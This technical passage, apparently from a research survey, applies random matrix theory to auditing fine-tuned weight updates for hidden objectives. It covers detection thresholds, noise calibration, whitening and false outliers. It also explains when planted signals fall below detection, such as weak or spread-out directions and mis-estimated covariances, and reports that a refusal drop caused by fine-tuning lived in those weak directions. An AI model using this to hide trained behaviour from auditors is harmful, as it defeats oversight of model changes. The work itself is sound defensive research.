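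The estimate works well for merging models. Hameed and colleagues used it to merge T5-Large models on seven language tasks and reached 79.8 percent average accuracy, against 74.7 for the next best method that needs no data. This nearly matched RegMean, which uses covariances measured from real data. They also merged three OLMo-3-7B models trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and instruction-following. The estimate averaged 54.2, second to a rival method's 55.1, while RegMean scored 49.4, the same as simply averaging the weights. Since measured covariances did worse than the estimate in that test, a good merging score is weak evidence that the estimate is close to the true covariance.

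The linear example also shows why a high cosine similarity to $\Sigma$ can mislead. Early in training, if $M$ has no preferred direction, $\Delta W^\top\Delta W$ is proportional to $\Sigma^2$, not $\Sigma$. At convergence it is proportional to the identity. Cosine similarity barely reflects the difference between $\Sigma^2$ and $\Sigma$. With variances of 100 and 1, the similarity between them is 0.95. A matrix that contains only the top direction also scores 0.95, while the identity scores 0.33. So when the inputs have one very strong direction, an estimate can score much higher than the identity and still be wrong about every other direction.

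$\Delta W^\top\Delta W$ becomes proportional to $\Sigma$ if the upstream gradients of different examples point in unrelated directions, as they would with random labels. The products $\delta^\top\delta'$ between different examples then average to zero, and only each example's product with itself remains. An objective that pushes many examples towards the same change in output makes the products between different examples positive on average. The estimator treats these products as error, but they are the part of $\Delta W^\top\Delta W$ where a consistent objective would show up, so they matter to an auditor.

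## When does a signal direction stand out from random noise?

Every matrix has a strongest direction, even a matrix of random numbers, so the strongest direction in $\Delta W$ is not by itself evidence of a consistent objective. Random matrix theory predicts how strong the top direction of pure noise would be, and how strong a signal direction must be to exceed it.

### The singular values of pure noise

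Let $\Delta W$ have $p$ rows and $q$ columns, with $q$ no larger than $p$ (otherwise take the transpose), and let $\gamma = q/p$. Gupta models the update as noise plus a planted direction:

$$\Delta W = N + \beta\, a b^\top .$$

The entries of $N$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The vectors $a$ and $b$ have length one, and $\beta$ is the size of the planted direction. From here on, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $s$ is a singular value.

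The calculations use the matrix $C = \tfrac1p \Delta W^\top \Delta W$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $\Delta W$ divided by $p$. If $\beta$ were zero and $\Delta W$ had far more rows than columns, $C$ would be close to $\sigma^2 I$ and all its eigenvalues would be close to $\sigma^2$. In real layers $q$ is comparable to $p$, and the small chance correlations between thousands of columns add up. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the result. As $p$ and $q$ grow with $\gamma$ fixed, the histogram of eigenvalues approaches the density

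$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1 \pm \sqrt\gamma)^2 .$$

This continuous mass is called the bulk. Its upper edge is $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, which corresponds to a singular value of $(\sqrt p + \sqrt q)\,\sigma$. So in a 4096×4096 layer, pure noise with entries of typical size $\sigma$ has a direction of strength $128\sigma$.

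### When a planted direction separates from the bulk

Define the strength of the planted direction as

$$\theta = \frac{\beta^2}{p\sigma^2}.$$

The noise matrix maps $b$ to a vector of expected squared length $p\sigma^2$, so $\theta$ compares the planted change with the noise along the same direction. In the limit of large matrices there are two cases. If $\theta > \sqrt\gamma$, the top eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of $C$ leaves the bulk, and its eigenvector $\hat v$ points partly along $b$:

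$$\lambda_1 \to \sigma^2(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right), \qquad (\hat v^\top b)^2 \to \frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta}.$$

If $\theta \le \sqrt\gamma$, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk and the overlap is zero. In terms of $\beta$, the signal stands out when $\beta > (pq)^{1/4}\sigma$. At this threshold, the planted direction has $1/\sqrt{pq}$ of the energy of the noise, so relatively smaller signals can be detected in larger matrices.

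In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved that the largest eigenvalue changes its behaviour at this threshold when the data are complex Gaussian samples, and conjectured the same threshold for real data. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives the version that fits weight matrices. It adds a low-rank matrix to a large rectangular random matrix, real or complex, and derives the limits of the singular values and singular vectors.

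For a 4096×4096 layer, $\gamma = 1$ and the squared overlap simplifies to $1 - 1/\theta$. The formulas then give the following.

| Size $\beta$ | Share of the noise energy | Strength $\theta$ | Top singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32\sigma$ | 0.006% | 0.25 | $128\sigma$ | 0 |
| $64\sigma$ | 0.024% | 1 | $128\sigma$ | 0 |
| $80\sigma$ | 0.038% | 1.56 | $131\sigma$ | 0.36 |
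| $128\sigma$ | 0.098% | 4 | $160\sigma$ | 0.75 |
| $256\sigma$ | 0.39% | 16 | $272\sigma$ | 0.94 |

The threshold is at $\beta = 64\sigma$, half the strength of the noise's top direction. Just above it, an auditor who interprets the top singular vector is interpreting mostly noise. At $\beta = 128\sigma$, noise inflates the singular value by a quarter, to $160\sigma$. The squared overlap there is 0.75, so the direction the auditor recovers is 30 degrees away from the true one.

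When a layer isn't square, the overlap above applies to the shorter side of the matrix. On the longer side, the denominator is $1 + 1/\theta$, which makes the overlap smaller. For an MLP up-projection with 3,072 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a planted direction with $\theta = 1$ has a squared overlap of 0.45 on the input side and 0.31 on the output side. The residual stream is the shorter side in both the up- and down-projections, so the stream direction is easier to recover.

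### Why the transition is sharp

An auditor who already knew $a$ and $b$ could calculate $a^\top \Delta W b$, which equals $\beta$ plus a random error of size $\sigma$. A planted direction with $\beta = 5\sigma$ would be obvious. The singular value decomposition instead searches over all pairs of directions, and some of them fit the noise very well. The planted direction has to be distinguished from the pairs that fit the noise best.

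This explains why the threshold is high, but not why it is sharp. For that, take a square layer and let $s_1, \dots, s_q$ be the singular values of the noise $N$. The equation that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derive for the singular values outside the bulk becomes

$$g(s) = \frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{s}{s^2 - s_i^2} = \frac1\beta .$$

Far from the bulk, $g(s)$ is close to zero. It rises as $s$ decreases towards the edge, because the denominators shrink. But the density of the noise singular values falls to zero like a square root at the edge, so in the large-matrix limit $g$ rises only to a finite maximum, which is $1/(64\sigma)$ for the 4096×4096 layer. If $\beta$ is larger than $64\sigma$, $1/\beta$ is below this maximum and the equation has a solution outside the bulk. For example, $\beta = 128\sigma$ gives $s = 160\sigma$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $64\sigma$, the equation has no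 solution above the edge, so no singular value separates from the bulk.

The slope of $g$ determines the overlap. At a square-root edge the slope becomes infinite, so the overlap is zero at the threshold and grows continuously above it.

### Tests for a single layer

In a finite layer, the top eigenvalue of pure noise fluctuates near the edge, following the Tracy–Widom distribution on a scale proportional to $p^{-2/3}$. Gupta's test standardises the top eigenvalue with the known centre and scale, then rejects the noise hypothesis if the result exceeds a quantile of that distribution. For a 4096×4096 layer with Gaussian noise, a 5 percent false-positive rate gives a singular-value cut-off of about $128.15\sigma$, barely above the edge.

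A planted direction needs $\beta$ of about $67\sigma$ before its predicted singular value reaches that cut-off. The test can detect an excess of $\theta$ over $\sqrt\gamma$ of order $p^{-1/3}$, which is 0.06 for $p = 4096$. This is because the formula for $\lambda_1$ has zero slope at the threshold, so the eigenvalue's gap above the edge grows with the square of the excess. Gupta incorrectly assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the excess, and so estimates an order of $p^{-2/3}$, or 0.004.

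The test also needs the noise level $\sigma$. Gupta estimates it by matching the median eigenvalue to the Marchenko–Pastur median, because a few strong directions hardly affect the median but would inflate an estimate from the total energy. The estimate is very precise if the noise model holds exactly, but a 1 percent error in $\sigma$ moves the predicted edge by $1.3\sigma$, much more than the $0.15\sigma$ between the edge and the cut-off. A bulk that differs slightly in shape from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution could easily cause a 1 percent error.

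Gupta therefore recommends calibrating the test by permutation. The auditor shuffles the entries of $\Delta W$ at random, recalculates the top eigenvalue, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled matrices whose top eigenvalue is at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling keeps the size of the matrix and the exact distribution of its entries but destroys any alignment among them. Gupta offers random sign flips as an alternative.

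But shuffling the entries and randomly flipping their signs can give different results. Suppose a 4096×4096 matrix contains only independent noise, but one column has three times the standard deviation of the others. The matrix's top singular value is about $204\sigma$. Shuffling spreads the large entries over the whole matrix and lowers the top singular value to about $128\sigma$, so the original value looks highly significant. Sign flips leave the large entries in their column and the top singular value near $204\sigma$, so the original value does not look significant. A significant result under shuffling may therefore mean only that some inputs have larger weight changes than others.

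Testing every matrix in a model makes false alarms more likely. With 168 matrices, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 5 percent false-positive rate per matrix produces about eight false alarms from pure noise. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent, the auditor has to use a p-value threshold of about 0.0003 for each matrix, and measuring a p-value that small takes more than 3,300 shuffles per matrix.

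### The Gavish–Donoho cut-off

When the aim is instead to reconstruct the signal, the analyst can drop every singular value below a cut-off. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) gives the cut-off that minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. For a square matrix with $n$ rows, it is $\tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}\sqrt n\,\sigma \approx 2.309\sqrt n\,\sigma$, or 2.858 times the median singular value if $\sigma$ is unknown. Both constants are different for non-square matrices.

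The number comes from a short comparison. Dropping the planted direction costs an error of $\beta^2$. Keeping its noisy version $s\,\hat u\hat v^\top$ costs

$$s^2 + \beta^2 - 2s\beta\,(\hat u^\top a)(\hat v^\top b),$$

so keeping it helps only if $s$ is less than $2\beta$ times the product of the two overlaps. In a square layer that product is $1 - 1/\theta$ and $s = \beta(1 + 1/\theta)$. The condition becomes $1 + 1/\theta < 2 - 2/\theta$, or $\theta > 3$. At $\theta = 3$ the singular value is exactly $\tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}\sqrt n\,\sigma$.

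In the 4096×4096 layer, this puts the cut-off at $148\sigma$, above the edge at $128\sigma$. Planted directions with $\beta$ between $64\sigma$ and $111\sigma$ are detectable in principle, but the rule discards them because keeping their noisy versions would add more error than it removes. An auditor who counts only the directions above the Gavish–Donoho cut-off will therefore undercount the detectable ones. The cut-off also has no associated false-positive rate.

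Abro and Tahir (2026) apply this rule to real updates in *Spectral Unforgetting*. Fine-tuning on one task often damages other abilities, and they suspect that random residue from thousands of small training steps causes part of the damage. For each weight matrix, their method, DG-Hard, drops every singular value of $\Delta W$ below the cut-off and adds the remaining update to the base weights. It uses no data or further training.

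The DG-Hard experiments covered 14 settings, with Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each fine-tuned on seven tasks. Every model was tested on nine other benchmarks. On average, DG-Hard undid 81 percent of the damage, kept 73 percent of the incidental gains and kept 97 percent of the accuracy on the trained task. The corresponding figures for averaging the old and new weights were 76, 56 and 98 percent. On a combined score for each setting, DG-Hard beat averaging on six of the seven Qwen tasks and tied on the other, but averaging won on four of the seven Llama tasks. Each setting used a single random seed.

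A smaller update might do less damage whatever the method, so Abro and Tahir also compared the methods in two settings after shrinking the updates to about half their original size. DG-Hard still scored 14 and 18 points higher than averaging on their 100-point scale. At its normal cut-off, it kept only 10 percent of the update's energy in one setting and 3 percent in the other, with almost no loss on the trained task. A few strong directions therefore seem to account for most of what the model learned about that task.

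The evidence that the rest is noise is weaker. Abro and Tahir show the spectrum of one matrix, an up-projection in the middle of the Llama model. Thirty of its 3,072 singular values lie above the cut-off, and the others lie at or below the bulk edge. They score the fit to the Marchenko–Pastur law as 100 percent minus the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. The whole update scores 93.1 percent, and the part that DG-Hard discards scores 94.0. These scores measure how similar the curves are and are not significance tests. A pure noise matrix of this size would score above 99 percent, because the singular values of independent noise follow the predicted curve very closely. A score of 93 or 94 is therefore evidence against exactly independent noise.

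The share of the update that appears to be noise also differs a lot between types of layer. In the gate and up matrices of the MLP, about 93 percent of the update's energy lies below the bulk edge in both Qwen and Llama. In the query matrices, the figure is 91 percent for Qwen but only 2.5 percent for Llama. Abro and Tahir suggest that Qwen's earlier training on long reasoning might explain this difference, but they haven't tested it.

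### Below the threshold

Below $\theta = \sqrt\gamma$, the top eigenvalue cannot be used to test for a signal. Baik and colleagues proved, for complex Gaussian data, that its limiting distribution is then the same with or without a signal. In the limit, its eigenvector also carries no information about the planted direction.

The other singular values still contain a little information. An auditor who knew $\sigma$ exactly could test the total energy of $\Delta W$. In the 4096×4096 layer with Gaussian noise, a planted direction at the threshold raises this total by 0.7 standard deviations, so a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would detect it 17 percent of the time. But an error of 0.024 percent in $\sigma^2$ would change the expected total as much as the signal does. The sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, divided by the square of their total energy, does not depend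 on $\sigma$. This ratio rises by half a standard deviation at the threshold, which gives a detection rate of about 13 percent at the same false-positive rate.

That shift is proportional to $\beta^4$, so a planted direction at half the threshold size produces a shift of 0.03 standard deviations. Combining layers would help. If all 168 matrices of a small model had a planted direction exactly at the threshold, the combined shift would be about 6.5 standard deviations. But small violations of the noise model add up across layers in the same way.

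Outside knowledge helps much more. Suppose $\beta = 32\sigma$, which is too weak to produce a separate singular value. An auditor who guesses both $a$ and $b$ can calculate $a^\top\Delta W b$, which will be about 32 standard deviations from zero if the guess is right. If the auditor knows only the input direction $b$, the squared length of $\Delta W b$ is still about 11 standard deviations above its average under noise alone. The guess could come from another fine-tune or from activations on suspicious prompts, but not from the same $\Delta W$, because searching that matrix would also turn up directions that fit its noise by chance.

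Real updates seem to have important changes among their weak directions. Fine-tuning Llama on medical questions raised its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 34.7 to 56.6 percent. When Abro and Tahir removed the weak directions, the score fell to 38.5. Random noise would hardly raise a knowledge score by nearly 20 points, so the discarded part must have contained something systematic, spread across directions that were each too weak to pass the cut-off.

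The safety tests matter even more for an audit. Training Qwen on Winogrande, a harmless task about resolving pronouns, reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 96 to 81 percent. Removing the weak directions, those below the cut-off, brought refusals back to 94.5 percent. In Llama, the same training reduced refusals from 88 to 75.5 percent, and removing the weak directions brought them back to 84 percent. Most of the drop in refusals therefore depended on the weak directions, and an auditor who examined only the strongest ones could have missed it.

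### Many planted directions, and sudden transitions

The threshold $\sqrt\gamma$ assumes that the number of planted directions stays fixed while the matrix grows. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, study signals whose rank $r$ is a fixed fraction of $q$. The planted directions then change the shape of the bulk itself. If they all have the same strength, they form a second continuous band, which separates from the noise only above a higher threshold. For a small fraction $r/q$, they find

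$$\theta_{\text{crit}} \approx \sqrt\gamma + \frac32\,\gamma^{5/6}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma}\right)^{2/3}\left(\frac rq\right)^{1/3}.$$

The cube root makes the threshold rise quickly. In a 4096×4096 layer, 64 equal directions are only 1.6 percent of the total, but they raise the threshold from 1 to about 1.6. Each direction then needs a size of about $81\sigma$ instead of $64\sigma$ to stand out.

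Spreading a fixed amount of energy over more directions weakens each one, which is the basis of Gupta's proposal to detect misalignment by rank. With very many directions, the threshold also rises, so spread-out updates are even harder to find as outliers than concentrated ones. But the spectrum then departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law even without a visible gap, so a test of its whole shape could detect updates that a search for outliers misses.

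The transition can also be sudden. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, consider noise whose eigenvalue density vanishes faster than linearly at the edge, where the usual density vanishes like a square root. They work with a symmetric noise matrix plus a planted term $\alpha vv^\top$. With $g(\lambda)$ now the average of $1/(\lambda - \lambda_k)$ over the noise eigenvalues, the outlier satisfies $g(\lambda) = 1/\alpha$ and its squared overlap with $v$ is

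$$-\frac{1}{\alpha^2 g'(\lambda)}.$$

At a square-root edge, $g'$ is infinite, so the overlap rises from zero at the threshold. With the faster decay, $g'$ is finite, so the overlap jumps to a positive value there.

One of their examples is a sample covariance matrix in which some samples count more than others. The counterpart in a weight update would be rows with unequal noise levels, very few of them close to the maximum. Whether the jump occurs then also depends on the shape of the matrix. Bocchi and colleagues find that in matrices of finite size, informative eigenvectors can appear well below the theoretical threshold, with large differences between random samples. If real updates have noise of this kind, two runs of the same fine-tune could differ in whether the trained direction is visible, but nobody has shown that they do.

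### What a separate singular value proves

All these tests compare $\Delta W$ with independent noise of equal variance. A top singular value above the edge shows that the update has structure that such noise lacks. This structure can come from a consistent objective or from noise that is stronger along some input directions than others, and the strength $\theta$ can't be used to tell which.

The linear layer in the earlier example has 1,000 input directions, one with 100 times the variance of the rest. Suppose it also has 1,000 outputs, and the weight change that training requires is a matrix of independent random numbers, so the targets favour no direction. At the earliest time in that example, when training has barely begun along the other directions, the top singular value of $\Delta W$ is about 48 times the bulk edge, and its right singular vector almost perfectly matches the high-variance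 input direction. Any of these tests that uses the Marchenko–Pastur edge would detect a very strong signal that comes entirely from the inputs.

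## What changes when the inputs are themselves concentrated in a few directions?

The tests fail on this example because they assume the wrong kind of noise. Training multiplies every error signal, including its random part, by an input, so noise in $\Delta W$ should be strongest in the directions where the inputs are strongest. A fair test has to assume noise of that shape.

### Noise with the shape of the inputs

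Suppose the upstream gradients contain nothing consistent, so every entry of every $\delta_t$ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Row $i$ of the gradient sum is $\sum_t \delta_{t,i}\,x_t^\top$, a random combination of the layer's inputs. Over $T$ tokens its covariance is $\tau^2\sum_t x_t x_t^\top = T\tau^2\,\Sigma$, and different rows are independent. The noise therefore behaves like

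$$N = \sigma Z\,\Sigma^{1/2},$$

where $Z$ has independent entries of variance 1. From here on $\Sigma$ is scaled so that an ordinary direction has variance 1, which makes $\sigma$ the noise level along an ordinary direction.

If one direction $v$ has variance $\ell > 1+\sqrt\gamma$ and all others have variance 1, the top eigenvalue of $C = \tfrac1p N^\top N$ separates from the bulk. Its position and its eigenvector's overlap with $v$ follow the formulas for a planted direction of strength $\theta = \ell - 1$. In a square layer with $\ell = 100$, the top eigenvalue is about $101\sigma^2$, the bulk ends at $4\sigma^2$, and the squared overlap with $v$ is 0.99. For a 4096×4096 matrix, the top singular value is then $643\sigma$ and the bulk edge is $128\sigma$, even though the model includes no objective.

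A variance far below 100 is enough to produce a false outlier. In a square layer, any direction with more than twice the ordinary variance will produce one. In the OLMo-2-1B activations that Ruscio and Thompson measured, the 50 strongest directions have on average 17 to 29 times the variance of the other 1,998.

Those other directions are not equally strong either. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, give formulas for any spread of variances. A direction with variance $\ell$, well above the rest, produces an outlier if

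$$\gamma\cdot\operatorname{avg}_\lambda\left(\frac{\lambda}{\ell-\lambda}\right)^2 < 1,$$

where the average is over the variances $\lambda$ of the other directions. If many of them are fairly strong, they widen the bulk and can hide $v$. The theorem also allows the entries within a row to depend on each other nonlinearly, so the false outlier does not require Gaussian noise.

A test that assumes equal variance therefore correctly rejects its null hypothesis here, but the rejection is not evidence of an objective. Calibrating with random sign flips, which handled the single loud column in the earlier example, does not help if $v$ is spread over many coordinates. Flipping each entry separately destroys the correlations between columns, so the flipped matrices lack the outlier and the original looks significant.

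The false outlier differs from a planted direction on the output side. Its left singular vector is close to $Zv$, which would change if training were repeated with different random errors. A planted direction $\beta ab^\top$ would produce roughly the same left singular vector, $a$, each time, but an auditor with a single $\Delta W$ can't make this comparison.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar false outlier in a real network. They trained a network with one hidden layer to predict age from photographs of faces, using many combinations of learning rate and initial weight size. With well-chosen settings, the leading right singular vectors of the first layer showed facial features that differed from the principal components of the images. When the learning rate was somewhat too high, training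 still converged, but to a poor solution, and the leading singular vectors closely matched the principal components. Park and colleagues explain the match with the argument above that if the error signal is incoherent, the average of $\delta W^\top\delta W$ over single updates $\delta W$ is proportional to the input covariance.

In the poorly trained networks, the leading direction also agreed between runs from different random starting weights. These runs shared their data as well as their objective, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a direction reflects the objective. But the experiment used whole weight matrices trained from scratch at a learning rate that a careful developer would avoid, so it doesn't show how common such outliers are in fine-tunes.

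### Whitening and its cost

An auditor who knows $\Sigma$ can even out the noise by multiplying the update on the right by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. With a planted direction $\beta ab^\top$ in the update, this gives

$$\Delta W\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = \sigma Z + \beta\,a\,(\Sigma^{-1/2}b)^\top .$$

The noise is now equally strong in every direction, so the standard threshold applies again. The planted term has length $\beta\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}$, and its strength is

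$$\theta_{\text{white}} = \frac{\beta^2\; b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b}{p\sigma^2},$$

which has to exceed $\sqrt\gamma$. The top right singular vector now estimates the direction of $\Sigma^{-1/2}b$, so the auditor has to multiply it by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to get back to $b$.

Whitening removes the false outlier, but it can also remove real signals. In a 4096×4096 layer, a signal with $\beta = 128\sigma$ has strength $\theta = 4$ in equal-variance noise. If $b$ is an ordinary direction, whitening leaves the strength at 4 and the signal is detectable. If $b$ is the dominant activation direction, with variance 100, the strength falls to 0.04, below the threshold of 1. A signal in that direction would be detectable only if $\beta > 640\sigma$.

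The unwhitened matrix would hardly help. Noise along the dominant direction has a length of about $640\sigma$. The signal moves the top eigenvalue only from 101 to 105 in units of $\sigma^2$, and chance alone moves it by about 2.2. An auditor who knew the output direction $a$ would do much better, because $a^\top\Delta W b$ would be $128\sigma$ with a random error of $10\sigma$.

This comparison holds the size of the signal in $\Delta W$ fixed, but an objective doesn't set that size directly. In the linear model, the early update is $tM\Sigma$, so the same required change produces a signal 100 times larger along the dominant direction than along an ordinary one, while the noise is only 10 times larger. So after whitening, $\theta$ is 100 times larger along the dominant direction. Whitening therefore hides a modest signal along a strong input direction, but a behaviour that needs a substantial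 change there can still stand out.

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ is a different correction, which undoes the early-training filter and turns $tM\Sigma$ into $tM$. The table compares the dominant direction with an ordinary one under each choice.

| Update multiplied by | Noise, dominant relative to ordinary | Signal from the same needed change, dominant relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 100 |
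| $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ | 1 | 10 |
| $\Sigma^{-1}$ | 0.1 | 1 |

No single correction removes the inputs' effect on both the systematic part of the update and the noise. Whitening, which multiplies the update by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, evens out the noise. But in the example where the needed change was a random matrix with no preferred direction, it leaves $tM\Sigma^{1/2}$, which still has an outlier along the dominant input direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead removes that outlier, but makes the noise strongest where the inputs are weakest. A direction with a hundredth of the ordinary variance would then have 10 times the ordinary noise and could produce a false outlier as large as the original one. So $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is better for testing for signal against noise, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is better for estimating $M$ when there is little noise.

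### When the estimated covariance is wrong

The auditor has only an estimate $\hat\Sigma$ of $\Sigma$, usually obtained by running the base model on substitute text. Whitening with $\hat\Sigma$ leaves noise with covariance $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ instead of the identity.

Suppose the true variance along one direction is $r$ times the estimate. If $r$ is above $1+\sqrt\gamma$ (2 in a square layer), a false outlier remains. If $r$ is below 1, the auditor has overcorrected and any signal along that direction looks weaker than it should. Adam can cause the same overcorrection even when the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ is exact, because it makes the noise follow the inputs less closely.

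The substitute text matters most for the directions being audited. Suppose a weapons-related direction has five times as much variance in the training text as in the substitute text. After whitening, it produces an eigenvalue of $6.25\sigma^2$, above the edge of $4\sigma^2$, with a squared overlap of 0.75. A planted signal with $\theta = 4$ would produce the same values. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons and a model trained to answer them would both have this outlier.

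Small errors in direction also matter. If the dominant direction has variance 100 and the auditor has its size right but its angle wrong, the leftover noise has a largest variance $r$ that satisfies

$$r + \frac1r = 2 + 98.01\,\sin^2\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the true and estimated directions. This reaches $r = 2$ at about 4.1 degrees. An estimate with a squared overlap of 0.99 is 5.7 degrees off, so it would leave a false outlier. Taking the dominant direction from $\Delta W$ itself fails for a different reason. Whitening along its top right singular vector divides that singular value by 10, from $643\sigma$ to $64\sigma$, and leaves the others unchanged. The false outlier disappears, but an equally strong outlier that came from the objective would disappear in the same way.

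Using too few tokens causes a more uniform error. With $n$ independent activation vectors in a square layer with $q$ input dimensions, the edge of the whitened noise rises from $128\sigma$ to $128\sigma/(1-q/n)$. The edge is at $142\sigma$ with ten vectors per dimension and at $129.3\sigma$ with a hundred. Even the smaller shift, $1.3\sigma$, is larger than the $0.15\sigma$ between the edge and the 5 percent cut-off. An auditor can allow for the shift or collect more tokens. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so an auditor needs more than $n$ tokens to match the accuracy of $n$ independent vectors.

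Whitening is unreliable along directions with almost no variance because it divides by a tiny, uncertain number. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$ reduces this problem. The constant leaves too little noise along those directions, which can hide a signal but can't create a false outlier.

### The right correction changes during training

Noise of the form $\sigma Z\Sigma^{1/2}$ describes early training. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, follow a linear layer for longer. Its targets come from a teacher, a fixed matrix that the layer should learn, plus random errors. Along a direction with input variance $\lambda$, the errors add noise to the weights of size proportional to

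$$\frac{1-e^{-t\lambda}}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

Early in training, the noise along an input direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is about $t\sqrt\lambda$, which matches $\Sigma^{1/2}$. At convergence it is $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so the noise is strongest along the weakest input directions. The inputs there are small, so fitting random errors takes large weights.

In their main example, half the directions are strong, with variance 1, and half are weak, with variance 0.01. At $t=1$ the strong directions have about six times as much noise as the weak ones. The two are equal at about $t=10.5$, and by $t=1000$ the weak directions have ten times as much. The auditor should therefore multiply $\Delta W$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ at the start, leave it unchanged around $t=10.5$, and multiply it by $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ at the end. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ at the end would make the noise more uneven, and the auditor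 cannot tell from $\Delta W$ alone how far training has gone.

Coeurdoux and colleagues give the teacher a single direction and ask when it produces an outlier. To keep the mathematics tractable they study the weight matrix plus its transpose, not $\Delta W$. They conjecture three outcomes, supported by calculation and simulation:

- a weak teacher never produces an outlier
- a strong teacher produces one that persists
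- a teacher of intermediate strength produces one that later merges back into the bulk, if the inputs are uneven enough.

In the third case, the strong input directions reveal the teacher first, and the weak ones then add enough noise to hide it. The overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and the teacher peaks between these two stages. When all inputs have equal variance, the outlier never disappears once it has formed. Smaller datasets make detection harder at every stage. The weakest teacher that ever becomes detectable has strength 1.69 with one example per input dimension, but about 41 with one example per hundred dimensions.

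The same rise and fall occurred in simulations with a smooth power-law spread of variances and in both layers of a small tanh network. In a one-layer attention model, the value matrix had an outlier from about $t=2$ to $t=50$, which was gone by $t=300$. The key matrix also developed outliers beyond those in runs without a teacher, but they overlapped with the teacher's direction no more than chance would predict. The teacher caused these outliers, but an auditor would be wrong to interpret them as the teacher's direction.

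Park and colleagues describe a related transition when the inputs have equal variances. In their linear model, each step of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the random starting weights by $1-\epsilon$ and moves the layer towards the teacher. The bulk shrinks while the signal grows, so the signal eventually separates from the bulk. With half as many outputs as inputs and starting weights of their standard size, this takes six steps at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 61 at $\epsilon = 0.01$.

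This delay would not occur in $\Delta W$. Subtracting the starting weights $W_0$ from their solution, with $W^*$ for the teacher, gives

$$\Delta W(t) = \left(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right)\,(W^* - W_0),$$

so signal and noise grow by the same factor, and the signal is visible either from the first step or never. With uneven inputs, the late disappearance that Coeurdoux and colleagues describe can still affect $\Delta W$, because the noise from fitting random errors remains after the subtraction. In the linear model, an auditor who knew both $\Sigma$ and $t$ could reverse the filter exactly and remove the dependence on time. If fine-tunes stop as early as the gradient comparisons on vision models suggested, they may never reach the stage where the signal disappears.

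### Input spikes in deeper layers

All of these corrections need the covariance at the layer in question, which may differ a lot from the covariance of the network's original inputs. Wang and colleagues calculate what happens to a spike as it passes through a fully connected network with random weights. They scale the activation function $h$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 on standard normal inputs, and define $b_h$ as the average slope of $h$ on those inputs. A layer first changes a spike of size $\lambda$ to

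$$b_h^2\,\lambda + 1 - b_h^2,$$

where the average eigenvalue is 1. For a rescaled tanh, $b_h^2$ is about 0.93, so a spike of 10 becomes 9.4. The layer's random weights then add noise of their own. The spike survives only if it exceeds a threshold of the BBP type, and even then its eigenvector is less closely aligned with the original structure. The losses multiply from layer to layer, so in a random network the structure of the data fades with depth. It fades more slowly in wider networks.

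Training can reverse the fading seen in random networks. In a simulation with two classes of data, 50 steps of gradient descent were enough to make the alignment between the leading eigenvector and the class labels increase with depth. A pretrained language model has had far more training, and its residual stream carries earlier vectors forward by addition, so random networks are a poor guide to its deeper layers. The activation function can also create spikes from inputs that have none. Wang and colleagues exclude that case by requiring the average second derivative of $h$ to be zero, which holds for tanh but not for functions like ReLU. The auditor therefore has to measure $\Sigma$ at each layer.

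A spike in the activations can be unrelated to the labels. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) studies four clusters of points in which each class consists of two opposite clusters. Passing the points through a layer of random weights produces two spikes that separate the clusters, but both are orthogonal to the class labels because the two classes have the same average. A spike that matches the labels can appear if the clusters are much further apart, if the number of examples grows with the square of the dimension, or if the weights already contain a relevant direction from earlier training. So the same data can produce spikes with or without label information, depending on the weights.

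### Outliers from the upstream gradients

The noise model so far assumes random errors are independent across outputs. If they aren't, the output side of the update can create outliers even when every input direction has equal variance.

In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) study this question using a two-layer network whose target depends on a single input direction. They split the first-layer weights into a part along that direction and a part orthogonal to it. Each training step uses a fresh example whose input coordinates are independent standard normals. Since the target does not depend on the orthogonal part of the input, one might expect the orthogonal weights to change like equal-variance noise.

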